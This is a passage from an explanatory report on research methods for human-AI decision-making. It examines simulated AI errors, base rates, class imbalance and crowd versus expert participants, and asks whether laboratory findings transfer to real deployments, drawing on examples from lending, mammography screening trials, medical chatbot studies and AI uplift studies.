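In 11 of the papers that Lai and colleagues surveyed, researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves. Raees and Papangelis found simulated AI in 7 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Simulating a model convincingly is difficult because real models make mistakes in complicated patterns. The model in the seasonal workers example wrongly flags the same type of applicant every time, which an officer could learn to spot. If a researcher scatters wrong answers at random, participants have no pattern to learn, and the study may wrongly suggest that people can't tell good advice from bad.

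The 15 studies with actual AI may have some of the same problems, because researchers who use a real model can still choose which of its errors participants see. Cau and Spano told participants that their loan model was 83% accurate, but it was right on only five of the eight scored requests. Anyone who believed the 83% figure would have followed the advice more often than its accuracy on those requests justified, and the study would have recorded this as over-reliance.

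Researchers add errors because they can't measure over-reliance without them. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a participant who sees 30 cases will get wrong advice once or twice, which is too few times to tell a careful person from a careless one. But someone who notices that the AI is wrong in three cases out of eight will probably become suspicious. An experiment with frequent errors could therefore make people look better at catching mistakes than they would be with an accurate model.

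### When half the applicants default

The base rate is how common an outcome is before anyone looks at a particular case. It is 50% in the invented loan study, and, as the earlier example with a 10% default rate showed, the same flag means much less when defaults are rare. Few lenders would survive a 50% default rate, so suppose that only 5% of a real bank's applicants would default and that the AI still flags 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. For 1,000 applicants:

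| | Half default | 5% default |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 400 | 40 |
| Repayers flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Defaulters not flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Repayers not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 17% |
| Share of unflagged applicants who repay | 80% | 99% |
| AI's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

share of flags that are right = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

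where d is the default rate, s is the share of defaulters that the AI flags, and f is the share of repayers that it flags. At a 5% default rate, this is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. There are so many repayers that even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than the AI finds defaulters.

The flags are still informative, because a flagged applicant is about 13 times as likely to default as an unflagged one. A bank that loses heavily on each default might reasonably refuse everyone the AI flags. But an officer who learned in the laboratory that four flags in five are right would greatly overestimate how likely flagged applicants are to default. She would also be wrong to be impressed by the AI's 80% accuracy, because approving everyone would be right 95% of the time.

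The mix of errors also changes with the default rate. At a 50% default rate, half of the AI's wrong advice consists of false alarms and half of missed defaulters. At 5%, false alarms make up 190 of the 200 errors. If people accept 70% of false alarms and 40% of missed defaulters, their over-reliance rate would be 55% in the balanced study and 68.5% at the bank, because a larger share of the errors there are false alarms. So an over-reliance rate measured on one mix of cases does not apply to another, even if people behave identically.

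A balanced set of cases can also hide base rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. Many people, including physicians, give the 80% detection rate as the answer. In the balanced loan study, a participant who made this mistake would still get the right answer, because the AI detects 80% of defaulters and 80% of its flags are also correct.

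Researchers balance their cases so that participants see enough of the rarer outcome. With a 5% default rate, a participant who judged 30 loan applications would see one or two defaulters, too few to show much about whether people catch them. Some tasks also have high base rates in real life. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, for example, 41.9% of the Pennsylvania offenders were rearrested, so a fairly even mix of cases is realistic there.

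### A model trained on the wrong mix

Class imbalance means that some outcomes are much rarer than others in a model's training data, which tends to make the model favour the common outcome. Von Felten and colleagues tested how this affects participants' reliance on a tool that diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They trained one model on artificial patients with equal numbers of each disease, and another on artificial patients of whom about 90% had dengue. On the same test cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%.

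The participants were 46 people in Britain, recruited online, with little medical expertise on average. Before starting, they read that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Each person judged 60 patients with each model, in random order. For each patient, they saw a list of symptoms, gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. Von Felten and colleagues selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both models appeared to be right half the time.

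| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right | 55% | 12% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 58% | 75% |

Both differences were statistically significant, and the first was much larger. With the unbalanced model, 39 of the 46 participants relied mainly on their own judgement, compared with 7 with the balanced model. Participants apparently noticed that the unbalanced model kept suggesting dengue and began to ignore it, even when it was right.

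Advice from the balanced model still reduced participants' odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the unbalanced model raised those odds by more than half. Over the 60 cases, people using the unbalanced model also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the model's bias and the participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The evidence on change over time is weaker because they decided to examine it only after registering their plans for the study.

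The design makes both results harder to interpret. Participants had read that dengue was very rare, but the balanced condition contained about as many dengue patients as patients with colds, and the unbalanced one contained extra dengue cases. Participants who believed what they had read would have rejected dengue diagnoses that the researchers counted as correct. Some of the apparent under-reliance, especially the 12%, may therefore have been a sensible use of the base rates they had been given.

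The experiment also varied the model's training data, not how often people met the rare outcome. It is good evidence that people can become dismissive of a model with an obvious one-sided error. This could happen at a bank that trained its model on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers and then used it on applicants of whom 5% default, since the officers would see many false alarms. But the experiment provides little evidence about vigilance, meaning how carefully people keep looking for something that seldom appears. It seems plausible that an officer who goes weeks without seeing a default would read files less closely. To test this, researchers would need long sessions with defaults as rare as they are at the bank.

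### The case for crowd studies and simulated AI

Defenders of these methods usually begin with sample size. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average, while Turchi and colleagues had ten specialists. If people in both groups varied equally, the margin of error with ten participants would be about five and a half times as wide. Crowd studies are also cheap. Von Felten and colleagues paid each participant £8.50 plus a £0.50 bonus, so 48 recruits cost about £430 before the website's fees. Few hospitals could spare 48 doctors for an experiment, and a bank would be reluctant to release its officers for long enough to try six versions of a screen.

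Simulated studies also give researchers more control, since they can give everyone the same cases and change only the AI's error rate. This would be impossible at a bank, where the error rate depends on the economy and the applicants. Researchers also need to know what happens when an AI gives confident, wrong advice, and they can test this safely in a simulation because wrongly refusing a fictitious loan harms nobody.

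Laypeople are the right participants for some tools. The public already uses symptom checkers, so von Felten's participants were reasonable stand-ins for the people who would use a tool like the one tested. Invented tasks avoid the problem of expertise. In some of the papers surveyed by Lai and colleagues, participants chose medicines for aliens, a task at which doctors have no advantage over crowd workers. Pairing a realistic task, such as setting bail, with participants who know nothing about it is more worrying. The experiment looks closer to deployment than one with an invented task, but its participants lack the knowledge that lets a judge notice a bad recommendation.

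Testing 3,000 crowd workers instead of 300 would tell researchers more precisely how crowd workers behave, but nothing more about loan officers. How serious this is depends on the claim. Many people, including physicians, neglect base rates, so a crowd study that finds this mistake has probably found a general tendency. The rate at which crowd workers accept wrong advice is much less likely to apply to professionals, because it depends on effort, knowledge and stakes.

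Researchers can combine experiments on laypeople with studies of domain experts, as Zelun Tony Zhang did in a doctoral thesis. In Zhang's experiments, laypeople doing simple tasks over-relied on AI most when decisions were difficult and after repeated use, and a common type of explanation did not prevent it. Zhang then ran qualitative studies with domain experts to explore other ways for AI to support their decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche recommend repeating existing studies with different groups of people, which is a more direct check. For example, a team could use crowd workers to narrow six versions of a screen down to two, then test only those two on loan officers, with the bank's own mix of applicants and an AI that makes its own mistakes.

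## When a laboratory finding carries over to deployment

A team that uses crowd workers to narrow six screens down to two is betting that the four rejected screens would also have done badly with loan officers. Anyone who applies a laboratory result to a deployment makes a similar bet. The argument against doing so runs as follows:

1. The experiments leave out some factor, such as information that only the human has.
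2. The deployment contains that factor.
3. The factor changes the effect that the experiments measured.
4. So nobody can assume that the finding holds in the deployment.

Premise 1 is well supported, since 66 of the 72 experiments in the 2023 review shared the same simplifying assumptions. Checking premise 2 requires only some knowledge of the bank. The argument depends most on premise 3, because without it the argument would rule out every experiment. For instance, nobody would reject the result of the invented loan study just because no participant worked in the bank's building.

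A factor can also change everyone's scores without changing the effect. In the table, the same AI produces the flags in all three places. Bank A has more experienced officers than the laboratory had. Bank B's officers interview applicants, but they ask fewer questions once they can see the flags.

| Right decisions per 100 | Without flags | With flags | Effect of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 70 | 78 | +8 |
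| Bank A | 80 | 88 | +8 |
| Bank B | 84 | 82 | −2 |

Both banks differ from the laboratory, but the finding that flags add eight points holds only at Bank A.

Critics often support premise 3 with a plausible story, such as the one about officers asking fewer questions. Such a story is enough to make the finding uncertain, but not to show that it is wrong. The evidence needed depends on who is making the claim. A bank that plans to refuse people loans based on an experiment should want evidence that the missing factors don't matter much, while a critic who says that the flags will do harm needs evidence that those factors do matter.

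Defenders of simple experiments rightly reply that many of them test a mechanism and do not try to predict the size of an effect. Invented loans are fine for testing whether people read files less closely once the AI has been right 20 times in a row, and if the habit forms within an hour, the bank has a reason to watch for it. But the mechanism might be too weak to matter at the bank, or something else might cancel it. At Bank B, the flags may well help officers notice risky loans, yet the lost questions hurt decisions more than the flags help. This defence doesn't apply to a paper that recommends a screen because it raised accuracy by eight points, since that recommendation depends on the size of the effect.

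All of this assumes that the finding is real, since a result that would disappear in a second laboratory cannot be expected to carry over to deployment. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of such papers while working on AI for financial decisions. Fewer than 10% of the papers had data in a public repository, few teams had registered their plans in advance, and most of the researchers he emailed for materials never replied. He did not count systematically, so this is one reader's impression.

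### A test for matching studies to deployments

Guerdan and colleagues suggest a way to judge whether a study is likely to apply to a particular deployment:

1. Decide whether the deployment's decisions can affect the outcome.
2. Use knowledge of the field to list the sources of target variable bias that are likely there. A school that allocates tutoring may have poor measures of learning, and its records reflect past tutoring. Someone who estimates forest cover from satellite images may have neither problem.
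3. Check whether the study used the same kind of task.

Guerdan and colleagues demonstrate this on the jellybean study, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which varied how long an algorithm took to give its advice on simple visual tasks, both online and in person. When the algorithm was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's. Because the three simplifying assumptions are close to true for jellybeans, Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the finding should transfer most readily to deployments where those assumptions are also close to true, such as estimating forest cover.

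Lending differs from a jellybean study because a bank's decisions determine who gets the chance to repay. Parole differs in the same way, yet one of the researchers uses it in a summary to explain why slowing an algorithm down might be worthwhile. The jellybean study is therefore weak support for delaying advice to a parole board.

Failing the test does not show that a delay would be useless at a bank. Its usefulness there depends on how each missing factor might affect the response to a delay. The answers below are guesses, but researchers could test most of them.

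| Factor at the bank | Possible consequence for delayed advice |
|---|---|
| The officer has interviewed the applicant | The wait gives her time to recall the interview, so a delay might help more than it did in the laboratory |
| She uses the system for months | She starts answering email during the wait and stops reflecting |
| Default is a flawed proxy for creditworthiness | She may learn to follow an AI that is good only at predicting the flawed record |
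| Refused applicants have no repayment record | Her reaction to the wait is probably the same, but the bank can't fully measure whether her decisions improved |

Selective labels (last row) affect the bank's records, so they give little reason to doubt that a delay makes people follow accurate advice more. But they are a serious obstacle to showing that a delay improves lending decisions.

According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people think that prediction is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they take a human's slowness as a sign of care, but not an algorithm's. Lending, unlike counting jellybeans, involves prediction, so loan officers might trust a slow AI less even when it is good. The two results don't strictly conflict, because trust and behaviour can differ. Still, the test by Guerdan and colleagues would have missed this problem,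 because their diagram leaves out people's beliefs about what algorithms find easy.

Another limit of the test is that it sorts tasks into only two kinds, so it can group very different tasks together. The appendix suggests that findings from the study of toxic comments may carry over to tasks about house prices and jellybeans, since no decision affects the outcome in any of them. But people disagree about which comments are toxic, and they don't disagree about a careful count of jellybeans.

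A study can also pass the test while sharing an unsolved problem with the deployment. For a bank, the test would favour Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, but past lending decisions also shaped the experiment's records, so its participants' scores may contain the same errors as the bank's own statistics. The test is an easy way to spot a poor match, but it gives much less assurance that findings from a well-matched study will hold in deployment. Guerdan and colleagues did not check whether studies that pass it predict deployment results better than studies that fail.

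### The same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

The most direct way to test premise 3 is to observe the same decisions in both settings. Radiologists have done this with screening mammograms (breast X-rays), which they use to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had personally read in the clinic and others none of them had seen. Both sets contained more cancers than usual. The researchers compared the ratings with the original decisions about whether to recall each woman. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their performance there varied less from one radiologist to another (p < 0.01).

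No AI was involved, so this shows that the laboratory changed how well people performed, not that it changed the effect of AI advice. But a study that exaggerates the differences between radiologists would probably also exaggerate the benefit of a tool that helps the weaker ones catch up.

A later study, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), added AI. It used mammograms from 758 women in a Swedish hospital's screening programme, half of whom had a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three radiologists shared the reading, with two readers for each mammogram, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The system gives scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a cut-off at which it raised about as many false alarms as an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The table counts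 women whom at least one of the two readers flagged.

| | Women with cancer flagged (of 379) | Healthy women flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 241 (64%) | 17 (4%) |
| Laboratory, no AI | 318 (84%) | 126 (33%) |
| Laboratory, with AI | 295 (78%) | 57 (15%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 15 (4%) |

In the laboratory, the AI prevented 69 false alarms and led the radiologists to flag 23 fewer women with cancer. Neither effect could easily have occurred in the clinic, where the original radiologists had raised only 17 false alarms and flagged fewer cancers than the AI did.

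Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that the AI pulled the radiologists towards its own balance of missed cancers and false alarms. If that is right, the AI's effect depends on how many cancers radiologists flag without it. An AI that flags 261 would reduce the number found in the setting where radiologists flag 318 on their own, and increase it in the setting where they flag 241.

The study can't prove this, because the laboratory differed from the clinic in several ways at once. The laboratory used different radiologists, who did not have the women's earlier images, biopsy history or reported symptoms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the main cause was the high share of cancers, which the radiologists were not told about but gradually noticed. The records also favour the original radiologists, because when they recalled a woman, further tests could confirm her cancer. A cancer that only the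 laboratory readers spotted counts as a false alarm unless someone diagnosed it within two years.

Adding extra cancers to a test set can also distort comparisons between people and AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* lists this as a limitation. People who know that the set contains extra cancers may recall more women, while an AI with a fixed cut-off is unlikely to be affected. The AI can therefore look better than radiologists partly because the test set has changed only the radiologists' behaviour.

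Results from the Swedish MASAI trial fit the idea that the starting point matters. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or to screening with AI, which marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups. A hospital that had relied on the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues would have expected AI to lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

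The trial used a different AI system and divided the work differently, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues note that earlier reader studies had also found that radiologists did better with AI, so laboratory research as a whole was not wrong about the direction of the effect.

### A laboratory finding that held

Some findings from very artificial tasks also hold in the clinic. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people searched images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, and other researchers have replicated the pattern many times. Participants seem to miss more targets simply because they seldom see one.

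If that happens to radiologists, it should be a serious problem. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening in North America finds three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, while the standard laboratory search task has a target in half the trials. But radiologists are experts with a strong reason to be careful, and their images stay on the screen until the reader moves on, so there was good reason to doubt that the finding would apply to them.

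Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in an urban hospital's screening service miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session.

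This result could still be consistent with the 2008 study, in which radiologists performed better in the clinic, because that study's measure of performance combined cancers caught with false alarms avoided. The laboratory readers in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues caught more cancers but also raised many more false alarms.

The finding about rarity carried over largely because the original experimenters varied how often targets appeared, which differs between the laboratory and the clinic. Had they fixed the share of targets at 50%, they would have learned only that people miss about 7%. Their exact percentages don't apply to radiologists, but radiologists also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Loan officers at a bank where 5% of applicants default will probably also miss a larger share of defaulters than participants do in an experiment where half the applicants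 default, although none of these studies involved loan files.

### Scoring the AI without its users

Evaluators often test language models by scoring their answers to a set of questions, without involving human users. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues tested how well such scores predict results when the public uses the models. They gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them to identify a possible condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

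On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, and they did no better than the control group. Bean and colleagues traced the failures to the interaction between people and models, and found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted them.

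This is strong evidence that a model's score can be a poor guide to its benefit, because the omitted factor removed the benefit entirely. It is weaker evidence about real patients. The participants were not ill, and a person with chest pain knows things about it that a written scenario leaves out and has more reason to keep asking questions. The models tested are also old by now, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the relevant facts. But the general lesson, that measuring how well people do with an AI requires testing it with people, probably doesn't depend on the model. The failure of the simulated patients suggests that software is not yet a safe substitute.

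### What a pooled average inherits

Banks may want to rely on an average of all the studies rather than on individual ones. The best-known average comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, whose data Berger and colleagues later recoded. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people working without AI, by about 0.64 standard deviations.

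Pooling makes an estimate more precise, but it can't remove an error that the studies share. Suppose each of 100 experiments has a random error of about 10 points, and each also overstates the benefit of AI at a bank by 5 points because none includes interviews. Then

- random error of the average = 10 / √100 = 1 point
- shared error of the average = 5 points

The average will look very precise but be 5 points too high, or 5 points too low if the missing interviews instead made the experiments understate the benefit.

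Each experiment in the meta-analysis had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together, which required a recorded answer for scoring all three. Most also gave people a single session without feedback, so the figure of 0.23 describes how people and AI combine under those conditions.

In the meta-analysis, combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI was better. A bank would therefore learn more from measuring its own officers and AI than from the meta-analysis's average. In the invented loan study, the AI scores 80 and people score 70, so based on the meta-analysis we would expect a loss from combining them. But the officer who also used her interviews scored 86, and most experiments include nothing like an interview.

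*AutoAnalysis*, the continuously updated meta-analysis from 2026, will keep reducing random error, but the error the experiments share will remain until more new experiments vary the missing factors.

### Studies of conversational AI

Experiments on language models face a further difficulty, because both the AI and the people using it may change before anyone can apply the results. Researchers call an experiment that compares people's performance with and without access to an AI a human uplift study, although some find no improvement. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six of the 16 concerned biology or biological risk, and the median study had 110 participants.

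One interviewee said that people often confuse how well users can use an AI for a task now with how well they would do a few years after its release, once they have become much better at using AIs. An experiment measures the first, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release usually needs to know the second. For a misuse risk such as help with building a weapon, a reassuring result from inexperienced users could be badly out of date within a few years.

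Choosing a comparison group is also difficult because almost anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Suppose people score 70 without AI and 78 with a bank's new assistant. If half of the control group secretly uses an equally helpful chatbot, that group will average 74, and the measured uplift will fall from 8 points to 4. Researchers would normally call this contamination. But if the bank's officers already use such chatbots at the same rate, 4 points is the right estimate of what the bank would gain by buying the assistant. The correct number depends on what would happen without the purchase, so researchers have to decide that before they design the control group.

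Developers may also update the model while a study is running, so that early and late participants use different systems. Paskov and colleagues list using a fixed version of the model as a possible solution. This protects the comparison within the study, but people may be using a different model by the time the study is published. Paskov and colleagues also list phased rollouts, in which an organisation introduces a system in stages and compares those who have it with those who don't.

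In studies of misuse, researchers have to replace the real activity with something safe. One interviewee working on cybersecurity worried about whether the study's practice environments were realistic enough. Seven of the 16 studies were at least partly about worst-case misuse, and the interviewees expected three studies would never be published, for proprietary or security reasons. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well such results apply.

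The interviews identify problems that practitioners notice but do not measure how often each one changes a result. The sample was also narrow, as 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company.

AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, would be even harder to study with the standard experiment. Suppose an agent emails a loan applicant to ask about a gap in her employment and then drafts a decision. Researchers can't replay this with past applications, because the files don't show how those applicants would have answered. The agent's actions also change what is in the file, so the loan officer is no longer judging a fixed case.

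Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose testing commercial AI systems on large panels of remote participants, who would describe how they used, adapted or abandoned a tool. They want to measure the variety in how people use AI, which they call "user entropy" and which other evaluators try to eliminate. This would improve on scoring the model alone. But their plan relies on proxy tasks for high-stakes risks, so it would leave out some of the same factors as older experiments. For example, a participant pretending to assess a loan could not interview the applicant and would not risk losing a job.

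### Silent trials and field trials

Before a bank shows its officers an AI's advice, it can run a silent trial, in which the AI scores real applicants as they arrive but the officers can't see its output. This tests the AI on the current mix of applicants, with the data as they really come in. It could reveal a fault like the Allegheny tool's database errors before the wrong scores reached anyone.

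Suppose the bank runs its AI silently on 1,000 applications, and 5% of the applicants would default. As before, the AI flags 80% of defaulters and 20% of repayers, which comes to 230 flags. The officers, who know nothing of the flags, approve 900 applications. Two years later, the bank looks up what happened:

| | Applications | Approved | Defaults among approved | Refused (outcome unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
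| Flagged | 230 | 180 | 25 (14%) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 770 | 720 | 8 (1%) | 50 |

The bank learns within weeks that the AI flags 23% of applicants, not the 50% it expected from the balanced experiment. After two years it also knows that the flags help predict default, because flagged borrowers defaulted far more often than unflagged borrowers. It still has no outcomes for the 100 people its officers refused, so a silent trial does not solve the problem of selective labels.

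It also can't show what officers would have done with the flags. If they had refused all 180 flagged borrowers, the bank would have avoided 25 defaults and lost 155 good loans. If they had ignored every flag, nothing would have changed. The real result would lie between these extremes, or outside them if the flags also changed how officers treated unflagged borrowers.

Silent trials raise an ethical problem in some settings, because a hospital that hides an AI's output may be hiding a correct warning about a patient whom the doctors have misjudged. But if the hospital skips the trial, doctors may follow wrong warnings. Nobody knows which risk is larger until someone has tested the AI on that hospital's patients.

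To measure the effect of advice, an organisation eventually has to show it to people making real decisions, as staff in the Dane County bail trial did. A field trial includes the pressures, private information and consequences that a laboratory leaves out, even if researchers haven't identified them all in advance. But the Dane County trial had only one judge, and habits can carry over from case to case unless researchers use something like the stepped double wedge design.

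Observing ordinary use is easier, but it makes the cause of a difference harder to establish. In Germany's PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, radiologists at 12 sites screened more than 460,000 women and chose for each examination whether to use AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. These conditions are much closer to daily practice than those of any reader study, but radiologists may have chosen to use AI on days when they were working more carefully, and statistical adjustment may not remove such differences. The MASAI trial avoided this problem by assigning women at random, and it also found more cancers with AI, so the radiologists' choices probably do not explain all of the German result.

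A bank with enough officers could also run the laboratory version of its screen on some of its own staff, using past applications, and measure the gain. It could then measure the gain in a randomised trial on new applicants. The difference between the two gains would be direct evidence on premise 3 for lending. If the gains differed, the bank could return to the laboratory and add the missing factors one at a time, starting with the interview, to find out which was responsible.
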